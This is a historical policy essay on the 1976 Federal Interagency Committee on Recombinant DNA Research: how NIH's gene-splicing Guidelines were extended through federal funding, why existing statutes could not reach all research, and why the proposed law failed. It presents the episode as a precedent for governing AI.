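# The 1976 Federal Interagency Committee on Recombinant DNA Research as a precedent for governing AI

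## The 1976 safety rules and the gap they left

The Federal Interagency Committee on Recombinant DNA Research (the Interagency Committee), a body of about twenty-five US government agencies, first met on November 4, 1976. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research in the United States, had just written safety rules for gene-splicing experiments, but the rules covered only its own laboratories and the researchers it funded. The committee had to work out how to extend them to everyone else. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, chaired the committee, and its Interim Report of March 15, 1977 appears in the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a volume of hearings. Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence, because they have many non-binding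 rules and it is unclear how far those rules can be extended without a new law.

### Gene splicing and its feared hazards

DNA is the molecule that carries a cell's hereditary information. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut it at chosen points with enzymes and join pieces from different sources in a test tube. The result is called recombinant DNA (rDNA). To copy a piece of DNA, a researcher attaches it to a vector, a small carrier such as a virus or a plasmid (a ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main DNA), and puts the combined DNA into a living host cell. As the host multiplies, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own.

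Much of the worry came from the usual choice of host, *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium with some strains that live in the human gut. The committee's Interim Report described the main fear, which was that foreign DNA might change a microbe unpredictably, and the microbe might then escape and infect people, animals or plants, or outcompete its natural relatives. Other critics feared new causes of cancer.

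None of this had happened. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped raise the alarm, said in March 1977 that, apart from certain work with toxins and antibiotic resistance, nobody knew whether the experiments could produce a hazardous organism. Two months earlier, *Testimony/California State Legislature* (Singer, 1977) had described the aim as protection against "an unlikely, uncertain, yet unacceptable event."

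### From the Gordon Conference to the Guidelines

Scientists in the field made the first moves. In July 1973 Singer co-chaired the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, where participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards. The Academy formed a committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments. It also asked for an NIH advisory committee to draft rules and for an international conference. Fredrickson described the same sequence to the Senate in *Summary Statement* (1977).

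About 150 people attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead behind physical and biological barriers, and that a few experiments should wait. They also made a first attempt to rank experiments by danger and match each rank to a level of containment. Compliance with these recommendations depended entirely on scientists' goodwill.

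NIH had meanwhile set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. Its first chairman was DeWitt Stetten of NIH, whom Singer listed as chairman in an article of late 1976. (The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* mistakenly names Fredrickson as first chairman.) RAC went through three drafts in 1975 and settled on a text in La Jolla, California, that December, voting on it item by item. Stetten then telephoned Fredrickson. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Stetten came back to the room with drooping shoulders and told the members that the director wanted a public hearing.

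No law required NIH to hold a public hearing, but Fredrickson thought it was the only way to lower the tension and prepare a defense against the criticism that was sure to come. The hearing took place in February 1976, before an advisory panel that included people from law, ethics and consumer affairs. RAC made some changes to the rules in April, and Fredrickson issued them (the Guidelines) on June 23, 1976. NIH (1976) pointed out in its announcement that they were stricter than Asilomar's.

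Fredrickson issued the rules before NIH had finished the environmental impact statement that federal law requires for major government actions. Finishing it could have taken years. Scientists were becoming less willing to follow the Asilomar agreements, Fredrickson recalled, and opponents in several towns were threatening to seek local rules or outright bans if no federal standard appeared soon.

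### How the Guidelines worked

NIH began by prohibiting some experiments. Researchers could not splice DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms or the riskier animal cancer viruses, clone genes for potent toxins such as botulinum or snake venom, or make plant diseases more virulent. They also could not give a microbe a drug resistance it does not acquire in nature if that might make the drug less useful in medicine or farming. For the time being, they could not deliberately release any organism containing rDNA. If a recombinant was known to make a harmful product, they had to work with less than ten liters of fluid unless RAC granted an exception.

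Everything else could proceed under physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which relies on hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside it. For biological containment, NIH allowed only one strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which had lived in laboratories for decades and does not normally colonize the human gut. The levels below follow Singer and, for details of the physical levels, the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a digest of the draft with reviewers' comments.

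| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice and trained staff |
| P2 | Limited access during the work; no pipetting by mouth; precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | A separate laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings; safety cabinets; gloves |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, showers and changes of clothing; decontamination of all air and waste |
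| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 with existing vectors |
| EK2 | A modified host or vector, with laboratory tests showing survival outside special conditions of no more than 1 in 100 million |
| EK3 | An EK2 system with further tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

RAC assigned each permitted experiment with *E. coli* both a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier could make up for a failure in the other. It assumed that foreign DNA was more dangerous the more closely its source was related to humans. It also set higher levels for "shotgun" experiments, which use an unsorted mixture of DNA fragments, than for work with a single purified piece.

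Experiments that used SV40, a monkey virus, as the vector illustrate this reasoning. A researcher would attach a foreign gene to SV40's DNA to carry it into animal cells growing in a dish. The cells were too fragile to survive an escape, so the concern was the virus, which infects people. Millions received it in contaminated early batches of polio vaccine in the 1950s with no sign of related harm, but it causes tumors in newborn laboratory animals. NIH therefore allowed such experiments only at P3 or P4, depending on the foreign DNA, and required a defective form of the viral DNA. Experiments with polyoma, a mouse virus that does not appear to infect people, also required at least P3, but the requirements for SV40 were stricter overall.

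These rankings were informed guesses, and reviewers of the draft said so. The lawyer Peter Barton Hutt argued that physical containment was too prone to human error to be trusted wherever there was any risk. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, thought the drafters had paid too little attention to new combinations of genes, whose escape nobody could reverse. Fredrickson later criticized RAC from the other direction, for lacking experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

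Responsibility for compliance began with the scientist in charge, who had to estimate the hazard, choose the safeguards and train the staff. The scientist's institution had to set up a biohazards committee, which inspected equipment and facilities and certified that they met the required safety level. NIH review panels then checked the hazard estimate when they considered the grant application. This division was deliberate, because most of the scientists wanted NIH, not colleagues at their own institution, to judge their experiments.

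### Guidelines instead of regulations

Lawyers call rules of this kind soft law: they set expectations without being directly enforceable as law. Guidelines, technical standards and voluntary commitments all belong here. Fredrickson stressed that the NIH rules were "guidelines, not regulations," and noted that most of the verbs were "should," with a few changed to "shall" after the February hearing. He wanted to avoid the formal procedures of the regulatory agencies because knowledge was moving quickly and the rules would have to move with it. (In the event NIH had left out any procedure for revising them, and a new version did not take effect until January 1979.)

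The rules were only advice for scientists without NIH grants, but a laboratory that had one could lose its funding for breaking them. Singer called this "a powerful sanction not a trivial one." As evidence that it worked, she pointed to researchers who had willingly destroyed material that was acceptable under Asilomar but prohibited under the Guidelines. Singer worked at NIH and was defending its rules, so her assessment is not neutral.

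### Who fell outside

The others included scientists employed or funded by the rest of the federal government. The committee's Interim Report counted 123 NIH grants involving rDNA, 52 at the National Science Foundation and eight projects at the Veterans Administration. The Department of Agriculture was still counting its own. By those figures, about a third of the known federal projects were not covered by the NIH Guidelines until the other agencies endorsed them in November 1976.

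Private companies were harder to hold to the Guidelines because they had no grant to lose. Their share of the work was probably small. *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies* (Fredrickson, 1977) put the federal share at 90 percent or more. But nobody had a proper count of what companies were doing, and two industry associations were still surveying their members in March 1977. The Harvard biologist George Wald, a leading critic of the research, told the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology that pharmaceutical and chemical executives had flatly rejected the Guidelines at a meeting with a Commerce Department official the previous November. The drug makers' association had since adopted them, but Wald suspected that companies meant to follow them in research but not in production.

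Local governments did not wait for Washington. On June 23, 1976, the very day NIH released the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for rDNA work. It held another on July 7. There, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, so it used NIH's own categories to decide what to stop. (The National Library of Medicine puts the hearings in the summer of 1977, but MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1978), a film of the proceedings, was shot in June 1976.)

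The council also appointed a review board of ordinary citizens. It extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The board recommended letting the research continue under special guidelines. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that in February 1977 the council voted down a complete ban proposed by Mayor Alfred Vellucci, then wrote the board's advice into a city ordinance.

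Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York held hearings too. By early 1977 the New York attorney general's environmental health bureau had recommended state regulation, and California's legislature was taking testimony. Fredrickson regarded this "Balkanization" as one of the most serious threats of the period. At a National Academy forum in March 1977, Norton Zinder, a biologist at Rockefeller University, said he was surprised to be supporting a federal law, but that different rules in different cities would end in chaos and hypocrisy. Singer viewed the local effort more favorably, saying the Cambridge board's report ought to quiet doubts about whether lay people could handle a technical question. Her view is compatible with theirs, since one can admire the Cambridge board and still not want every state to have its own.

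### How the committee came about

NIH came up with the idea of an interagency committee before the Guidelines were out. In May 1976, by Fredrickson's account, it urged David Mathews, Secretary of its parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), to ask President Gerald Ford to have the relevant agencies coordinate their rDNA work through such a committee. Mathews agreed, but nothing came from the White House.

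On July 22 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to the President. Kennedy (1976) sent Fredrickson a copy the same day. He said the letter dealt with applying the Guidelines in other federal agencies and in the private sector, and that his health subcommittee would take whatever action was needed. On September 22 Ford (1976) announced in *Memorandum for the Heads of Departments and Agencies* that Mathews would convene a committee, and told agencies that conducted or supported the research to cooperate. The committee first met on November 4.

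NIH had asked for the committee two months before the senators wrote, so they did not originate it, but they may well have sped it up. Fredrickson cited their letter, along with the local hearings, when describing the growing urgency of that summer. In the Interim Report, however, the committee credited only the Secretary, who convened it, and the President, who approved. The letter may also have affected the committee's scope. NIH's request in May and Ford's memorandum were both about federal agencies, while the senators also asked about private research, which ended up in the mandate. This influence on scope is inferred from the order of events, and nobody involved is on record as confirming it.

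The mandate had four parts:

1. review the nature and scope of federal and private rDNA activities;
2. determine how far the Guidelines could already apply to public and private research;
3. recommend, if appropriate, legislation or executive action to ensure compliance;
4. provide for the exchange of information on rDNA research across the federal government.

The membership followed from these tasks. Research agencies, which conduct or fund experiments, could report what work was under way and bind their own scientists. Regulatory agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration had, or might turn out to have, legal powers over private conduct. The State and Justice Departments also had seats. NIH supplied the chairman and the rules, but it had no power to enforce the rules on outsiders and did not want any. Fredrickson told the Academy forum that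 an agency that had helped set the standards should not also inspect laboratories and punish violations.

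## How the committee extended the rules and tested existing law

The committee asked federal agencies that paid for research to apply the Guidelines to their own scientists, which the agencies could do at once. The government needed legal authority to reach everyone else, so the committee had lawyers check whether any existing statute provided it.

### Who sat on the committee

Fredrickson told the National Academy forum in March 1977 that the committee included research agencies, regulatory agencies and some departments with a more general interest. The State Department, for example, handled relations with other countries and advised on the treaty against biological weapons, and the Justice Department contributed lawyers. Some members had more than one role. The Department of Agriculture paid for research and also regulated certain animals and plants, while HEW contained NIH and two agencies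 with regulatory powers, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Center for Disease Control (CDC).

Fredrickson told the forum that the committee included "approximately twenty-five" agencies, but about a week later he said "16 to 20" in testimony printed in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977). The difference probably comes from what he counted as an agency. The roster in the Interim Report, dated January 14, 1977, lists 17 departments and independent agencies. Counting the health agencies inside HEW and the two White House offices separately brings the total to 22. The roster also names 25 representatives, not counting alternates, the chairman and the executive secretary.

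The committee had no members from the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service (1982) may therefore have overstated its coverage when it later described the members as coming from all federal agencies that perform, fund or regulate rDNA research. Fredrickson told the House subcommittee that nobody had invited the Central Intelligence Agency and that the National Security Agency had no representative. He did not know whether either agency did rDNA research.

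### The endorsements of November 1976

According to the National Library of Medicine, the committee's goal was to replace the departments' uncoordinated approaches with a single set of guidelines. It spent its first meeting, on November 4, reviewing the history of the Guidelines and what other countries were doing. On November 23, less than three weeks later, the research agencies described their work and all endorsed the Guidelines, which achieved the committee's goal for the government's own research.

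NIH, the National Science Foundation, the Veterans Administration and the Agriculture Department had rDNA research under way. The Defense Department, NASA and the Energy Research and Development Administration had none, but agreed to follow the Guidelines in any future work. Endorsement required little of them because they had no experiments to change.

Some agencies had also decided to adopt the Guidelines before the meeting of November 23, which confirmed their decision. On November 11, two environmental groups asked HEW for regulation in the *Petition of Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. and Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*. They wrote that the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the energy agency had already formally adopted the Guidelines, citing Joseph Perpich of NIH, the committee's executive secretary.

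In March 1977 Representative Henry Waxman said the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment had heard testimony that the Department of Agriculture had not yet adopted the Guidelines. Fredrickson replied that the department had formally adopted them, and that the agencies' commitments covered outside grants and contracts as well as their own laboratories.

The Defense Department gave its endorsement, but its representatives had told the committee that national security might require halting exchanges of information or exempting certain work from the Guidelines. The committee decided it had no mandate to settle this and took no action. Fredrickson thought the decision belonged at a very high level, perhaps with the Cabinet or the National Security Council.

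### Funding as the means of enforcement

An endorsement is only a statement of policy, but these agencies, like NIH, could withdraw funds from scientists who broke the rules. When lawyers from six departments and agencies met at NIH in December 1976, they assumed for discussion that funding agencies could impose everything the committee wanted on research they conducted or supported, and spent their time on other research.

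Non-federal research was probably a small share of the total. If Fredrickson was right that the federal share was at least 90 percent, the November endorsements put nearly all American work under one set of rules without any new law. But he gave that rough figure in answer to a question from the audience, and the non-federal share of the risk may have been larger than its share of the research, because a company that moved into production would want to grow its organisms in much larger volumes than a university laboratory.

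The research agencies also began to build a common registry of federally funded projects. They worked with NIH and RAC on safety standards and on certifying new host-vector systems for biological containment. Meanwhile, NIH was setting up a formal liaison between RAC and Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the energy agency. Some such link was needed to keep the rules uniform, because RAC would go on revising its advice, and an agency that lost touch after endorsing the 1976 text could easily have ended up enforcing an old version.

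One weakness of enforcing rules through funding is that the agency policing the research also wants it to succeed. The Environmental Defense Fund and Natural Resources Defense Council complained that scientists doing rDNA experiments had written the Guidelines. They said the public had no chance to take part until February 1976, when a draft already existed. They also said that NIH then reduced the outside comments to ten typed pages of questions for RAC, and that RAC changed little except wording.

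George Pieczenik, a molecular biologist, told a House subcommittee in April 1977 that no scientist with a direct or indirect financial interest in the field should help regulate it or advise on which experiments to allow. He wanted a board of informed lay people, journalists, political and union representatives, and scientists from other fields.

Fredrickson accepted part of this argument when he told the forum that NIH should not inspect laboratories or enforce the rules. But NIH would still write the rules, and it had power over its own grantees because it approved their projects and could take away their money. The separation he wanted therefore applied only to researchers outside the grant system, and some other body would need legal power over them. When an audience member asked which body, he said he was not sure.

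### The four tests

The regulatory agencies had described their powers at the same November 23 meeting. The committee then formed a subcommittee, which Fredrickson also chaired, to study the relevant statutes. Every regulatory agency had a representative on it, and the agencies' lawyers took part. It met three times between December 13, 1976, and February 8, 1977.

Its task was to find out whether existing law could reach all rDNA research in the United States, whoever paid for it, and impose at least four requirements:

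1. a biohazards committee at the institution reviews the research before it starts;
2. the researchers obey the containment standards and prohibitions in the Guidelines;
3. they enter the project in a national registry when it begins, with safeguards for commercial secrets;
4. the government enforces all this through monitoring, inspection and sanctions.

Francine Simring of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, told the forum that the words about commercial secrets might allow companies to avoid registering. Fredrickson promised that the committee would address this. Its lawyers had already noted that the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from disclosure, and that a separate criminal statute forbids officials to reveal them without legal authority. On that reading, the government could require a company to register and still protect its secrets.

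### Workplace and chemical law

The lawyers focused on two statutes that seemed to give regulators broad powers. One was the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and to follow the standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA can enter workplaces, demand records and impose penalties.

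However, the Act's definition of "employer" excludes states and their subdivisions. Twenty-four states had agreed to follow OSHA's standards, but the lawyers did not expect more to join soon. State universities in the other 26 were therefore exempt. Self-employed scientists whose work put no employees at risk were also exempt.

Even where OSHA had jurisdiction, it could not easily rely on the general duty to remove recognized hazards, because nobody could show that all rDNA research was a recognized hazard. It would have to adopt the Guidelines as formal standards through a detailed rulemaking procedure, moving them ahead of standards for other dangers that were already waiting. It would also have to ban some experiments outright, and OSHA had never banned an entire activity.

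These problems affected universities and companies differently. A private drug company with laboratory staff is an employer in every state, so OSHA had jurisdiction over the firms that critics worried about most. For those firms, the obstacles were the rulemaking itself and whether OSHA would be willing to do it.

The Toxic Substances Control Act had taken effect only on January 1, 1977. Under section 6, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can restrict or prohibit the manufacture, use or disposal of a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment." NIH's scientists agreed that most rDNA materials would probably count as chemical substances. It was less clear whether a laboratory experiment counted as "manufacture."

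The best evidence that the Toxic Substances Control Act covered laboratory research came from an exemption. Section 5 requires manufacturers to notify EPA before they produce a new chemical, but exempts those who make small quantities solely for scientific experiments. Congress would have had little reason to exempt experimenters unless it regarded them as manufacturers. Section 6 has no such exemption, which suggests that EPA could use it to regulate laboratories. The lawyers took this argument seriously but expected that EPA would have to defend it in court.

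The exemption was also the Act's worst defect for the committee's purposes. Advance notice to EPA amounts to registration, and Congress had specifically excused laboratories from giving it. The lawyers doubted that EPA could require registration under section 6 instead, since that would undermine Congress's intent in section 5. They also pointed out that private citizens could sue EPA for failing to carry out its mandatory duties under the Act, so in some cases the agency might be sued whatever it did.

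### Transport law and the petition to use public health law

The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act was much narrower. It let the Department of Transportation regulate the packing, labeling, handling and routing of dangerous goods in interstate commerce, so it could not cover experiments whose materials were never shipped. In November 1976 the department had asked for public comment on whether its rules for disease agents should also cover biological materials from genetic studies, such as rDNA.

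Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act was more contentious, because the Environmental Defense Fund and Natural Resources Defense Council had based their whole petition on it. The section allows the Secretary of HEW to issue regulations to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The groups wanted the Secretary to hold a public hearing on whether the research should go ahead and under what conditions, and then to write binding rules for everyone. Until then, they wanted him to make the Guidelines compulsory, although they took no position on whether the Guidelines were strict enough.

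The groups based their legal argument on NIH's documents. In its draft environmental impact statement, NIH had acknowledged that rDNA work might produce organisms that cause disease. Its Guidelines also required shipments of rDNA material to follow existing rules for disease agents, which HEW had issued under section 361. The groups reasoned that if the risk of disease allowed the Secretary to regulate shipments, it must also allow him to regulate laboratories, where people were more likely to be exposed. In January 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger introduced a House resolution asking HEW to use the same section.

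The subcommittee rejected the petition's reading of the law. To regulate all rDNA research under section 361, HEW would need a reasonable basis for concluding that the products of all such research are communicable and may cause human disease. The section also does not protect plants, animals or the general environment, which the Guidelines were also meant to protect. The groups' shipping argument is good evidence that section 361 could cover some of the research, including much of the work with *E. coli*, but it does not show that the section could cover an experiment with no plausible connection to human disease.

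OSHA, EPA and HEW all faced a version of this problem because their statutes depended on an identifiable hazard, whereas NIH had written the Guidelines because nobody knew whether there was one. Fredrickson told the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment that the odds of producing a strain harmful to people, or to the plants they depend on, might be one in a million. He called the Guidelines deliberate and appropriate "overkill." A scientist can defend strict rules on those grounds, but the same testimony would have weakened the case of a regulator who had to prove an unreasonable risk.

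The subcommittee quickly dismissed the remaining laws. The Clean Air Act, the water pollution law and the new waste law applied at most to isolated aspects of the research. The FDA probably had no authority until the work led to products in the fields it regulated, and the Department of Agriculture could regulate only animals and plants. The CDC could license clinical laboratories but not research laboratories.

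### A laboratory that no law clearly covered

Suppose a biologist at a state university wants to put plant genes into *E. coli*. The state pays for everything, the university has no federal money for rDNA work, and the state is one of the 26 that had not accepted OSHA's standards. The table applies the lawyers' findings to this case.

| Possible authority | Effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Grant conditions | None, because there is no federal grant to withdraw |
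| Occupational Safety and Health Act | None, because the state is not an "employer" under the Act |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Possible restrictions if EPA finds an unreasonable risk and wins in court; probably no duty to register |
| Hazardous Materials Transportation Act | Rules on packing and labeling if the laboratory ships dangerous material |
| Section 361 | None, unless there is reason to think the organisms could spread disease among people |

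The biologist could start work without a biohazards committee and without telling the federal government. The university might choose to follow the Guidelines, and a city or state could make its own rules, as Cambridge had done. There were probably few laboratories like this one, but the committee had asked whether the law covered all research, and even a few exceptions meant that it did not.

The lawyers who met in December agreed that the President could not close the gap with an executive order. Where no statute allowed the government to regulate research that had no federal funding, an order could not create that power. They added in a footnote that this was particularly true of an institution with no federal funds for other rDNA research. Presumably they thought the government had more leverage over an institution that had such funds, since it could attach conditions to them.

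They also considered combining the agencies' powers. If two agencies could each regulate a different kind of rDNA research, perhaps one could delegate its authority to the other, so that a single agency would regulate both kinds. The lawyers did not decide whether this was legal. The only precedent any of them could remember involved the Customs Service, and in that case a statute had specifically allowed the delegation.

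### The committee's conclusion

The subcommittee concluded that existing law could impose some of the four requirements on much of the research, but that no single authority or combination of authorities would "clearly reach" all of it and meet every requirement. A broad reading of the statutes might cover most rDNA research, but the members generally agreed that regulations based on such a reading would probably be challenged in court.

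The subcommittee's finding did not rule out federal action under existing law. An agency more willing to go to court could have used that law to regulate part of the field, and the environmental groups wanted HEW to try. The subcommittee had set a high standard by asking for clear authority over all research. It had some reason to, because partial regulation would have left different laboratories under different rules, and an agency that lost in court might have ended up with less authority than it had seemed to have.

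On February 25, 1977 the full committee adopted the subcommittee's report and agreed that the country needed a new law.

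## The proposed statute, its failure and the voluntary system that followed

The committee met on March 10 and 14, 1977, to agree on what the new law should contain. It sent its Interim Report to Joseph Califano, the new Secretary of HEW, on March 15, and Califano released it the next day. He said it would be unusual to regulate basic science in this way, but that the potential hazards warranted it for the time being. HEW would start drafting a bill immediately.

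### The committee's proposals

The committee wanted HEW to be the regulator. Fredrickson told the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment that the committee had taken into account NIH's work on the Guidelines and the CDC's and FDA's experience regulating infectious agents and biological products. HEW would adopt the Guidelines as its first standards, so private laboratories would start under the same rules as NIH's grantees.

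The law would apply to the "production or use" of rDNA molecules, not just to research, so regulators would not have to decide where research ended and pilot production began, and a company could not avoid regulation by arguing that its work was no longer research. If another agency, such as EPA, was better equipped to handle an activity, the Secretary "should" defer to it. Representative Andrew Maguire asked whether this left the Secretary free to refuse. Fredrickson replied that the committee had chosen the verb after long debate, because one person had to make the first decision.

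Anyone starting a project would have to register it with the government but would not have to wait for approval. The facility would need a license, and by accepting one would take responsibility for the work and the people there. The committee thought this was enough to monitor safety, so it did not propose licensing projects or individual scientists. As a result, a company would have faced less federal scrutiny before an experiment than an NIH grantee, whose project a review panel had to approve first.

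Federal inspectors would check compliance, and the law would protect employees who reported violations, since they might notice things that an occasional inspection missed. The law would expire after five years, so Congress would have to reconsider the subject once scientists knew more about the risks. The committee did not ask for federal strict liability, which would have made laboratories pay for any harm they caused even if they had been careful. Anyone injured would have had to rely on existing law.

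The final proposal also addressed Francine Simring's objection about commercial secrets. Companies would have to give the regulator all relevant safety and scientific information, and the regulator would keep proprietary details confidential. This would limit what the public could learn about a project, but companies could not cite secrecy to avoid registering.

The committee also recommended preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state and local law. It reasoned that an escaped organism could spread beyond any one city or country, so a single set of national standards should apply. If a state passed a law with requirements identical to the federal ones, HEW could agree to use the state's resources to enforce them.

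### The administration's bill

Senator Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, on April 1, 1977, about two weeks after the committee reported. HEW's patent counsel, Norman Latker, circulated the text to universities in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*. The bill gave HEW 90 days to issue the Guidelines as interim standards. Licenses would last up to three years, and HEW would have to register any project whose application contained the required information. A violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each day it continued, and a willful violation could bring a prison sentence.

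The bill mostly followed the committee's outline, but it had no special protection for trade secrets. Latker pointed out that the Freedom of Information Act would therefore govern whatever companies submitted. Two national advisory bodies had already found that the Act's exemption for commercial information gave scientists unpredictable protection, though the committee's lawyers had been more confident in it.

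The administration also rejected the committee's advice on preemption. Later bills took a position between the two, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Treatment of state and local rules |
|---|---|
| Interagency Committee, March 1977 | Federal standards override them; states with identical laws may help enforce them |
| S. 1217 as introduced, April 1977 | HEW must let a state or city keep its rules if they are at least as strict |
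| H.R. 7897 (1977) and the two-year House bill of 1978 | A local rule survives only if it is stricter and is necessary to protect health or the environment |

Latker enclosed a Washington Post article that criticized the change. The writer feared that strict local rules would drive research out of some universities, or even underground. The article also noted that the federal government had insisted on overriding local rules about the amount of meat in a package of bacon.

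Kennedy did not fully support the bill he was introducing. He wanted the public to take part in decisions, and suggested a commission within HEW whose members would mostly come from outside biomedical research. He also asked why the bill set no standards for researchers' qualifications, and whether there should be a limit on the number of P4 laboratories.

### Why no bill passed

Congress had many alternatives to the proposed statute. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, counted 16 bills in 1977 alone and more than 100 witnesses before four subcommittees. At one extreme, a bill would have stopped all the research until the risks had been assessed. None of the bills reached the floor of either house.

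S. 1217 came closest to passing in the Senate. The Human Resources Committee reported it in July 1977, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Johnson, 1982). In October, the Senate placed it on the calendar among subjects "on the table" at the request of Senator Robert Byrd. A week later, a subcommittee of another Senate committee began its own hearings.

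By then scientists had organized against the legislation. NIH had helped alert them in February by inviting scientific leaders to read passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties. Fredrickson recalled that this and the bitter Academy forum two weeks later ended their indifference. Kennedy then revised S. 1217 "radically," and scientists and their organizations appealed strongly to Congress. By Fredrickson's account, legislators' enthusiasm faded steadily over the next year.

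Some critics of the research disliked the bills too. George Wald wanted binding controls, but he told the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology that a licensing bureaucracy would keep growing until it stifled every kind of experimental science. He preferred to confine the riskier work to one or a few isolated laboratories.

Burke Zimmerman blamed Congress's procedures as well. He had sent HEW the environmental groups' petition in 1976 and had since joined the staff of the House health subcommittee. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum from early 1978, he wrote that everyone involved had always agreed on the Guidelines as the safety standards. The 1977 bills contained so much administrative detail that they attracted a "deluge" of amendments, and they stalled in committee or soon after. He thought most outside objections came from scientists who did not understand administrative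 law. Zimmerman was promoting a new bill, so he had a reason to present the old disputes as misunderstandings.

Scientists were also becoming less worried about the research itself. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of rDNA studies, was harmless and that inserting rDNA could not make it cause disease. The Senate committee still approved S. 1217 a month later, but the finding made it harder to argue that the country urgently needed a law.

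The two-year bill of 1978, H.R. 11192, helps show which disputes mattered most, because its drafters had tried to remove them. They met with Fredrickson and others in December 1977 and settled on an interim measure. It would have applied only the containment and experimental sections of the Guidelines to everyone, leaving out the section on responsibilities because it was too closely tied to NIH grants. HEW could inspect laboratories or delegate most of that work to local biosafety committees. It could suspend its own grants, impose a $5,000 fine or go to court, and it could quickly exempt experiments that posed no significant risk. The bill would keep a commission, but only to study policy.

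Fredrickson called this "the most promising solution yet proposed." Two House committees approved the bill in March and April 1978, each with dissenting members, but it went no further. Disputes over licensing or a powerful commission cannot explain its failure, but preemption was still unresolved. Zimmerman expected it to be the most debated section, with university administrations lobbying for strong preemption and environmental groups opposing it. Most likely, Congress could not settle this conflict while the issue was urgent, and by 1978 it had little reason to keep trying because the Guidelines already covered federally funded research and the feared hazards looked less and less likely.

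Another option was to use section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, as the environmental groups had asked. The administration reviewed this idea again in late 1977 and, according to Zimmerman, found that it would work legally but might set an undesirable precedent for regulating other activities. The committee's lawyers had reached a more negative conclusion a year earlier. Zimmerman had backed the petition, so his account may be biased in its favor.

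### The revised Guidelines

NIH meanwhile had to revise its own Guidelines. RAC began the work in January 1977, six months after they came out, but it went slowly because there was no set procedure for changes and Califano's staff examined the draft closely. HEW published the draft for comment in July 1978, mailed it to more than 2,500 people, and held a public hearing in September under its general counsel. The new version took effect on January 2, 1979.

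The new version lowered containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It incorporated most of the recommendations from an expert meeting on viruses at Ascot, England. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), a history of the European side of the debate, says the new Guidelines suggested a shift in the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions.

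The revision also set out a procedure for future changes:

1. Anyone could propose a change to NIH.
2. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting and invited comments.
3. RAC discussed it in public and voted on a recommendation.
4. The NIH director made the final decision and published it.

NIH then amended the Guidelines about every three months. By July 1981 it had exempted experiments with K-12 and a few other hosts. That year the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the rules into a voluntary code without penalties. RAC considered several versions of the idea and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

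RAC began with 14 members, all scientists, and added two people from outside science in 1976. After the revision it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had knowledge of law, public attitudes, the environment, occupational health or similar subjects. The Secretary of HEW now appointed them. Federal agencies received nonvoting seats, and local biosafety committees had to include at least two people with no connection to their institution. According to the National Library of Medicine, Fredrickson had doubts about lay members but came to think they eased the political tension. Ray Thornton, a former congressman who had chaired House hearings on the research, became RAC's chairman.

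### How companies came under the rules

Evidence from the time points against the National Library of Medicine's further statement that the FDA and other agencies "compelled" private laboratories to follow the Guidelines. When HEW released the revised Guidelines in December 1978, Califano asked the regulatory agencies to extend them to private research using their existing powers. The FDA responded on December 22 by announcing only that it intended to propose regulations. Fredrickson described these efforts as helpful in "exploring an alternative to a new law."

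In January 1980 NIH added a section titled "Voluntary Compliance" to the Guidelines. It allowed a company to register its experiments, ask for advice, and have NIH certify new host-vector systems or check that its biosafety committee met the requirements. The section also explained how NIH would protect trade secrets, which S. 1217 had failed to do. The same month, Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill to make people outside the Guidelines notify HEW of their work, which suggests that agencies were not already compelling companies to comply. Congress did not act on the bill. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that no national law made the Guidelines mandatory for industry.

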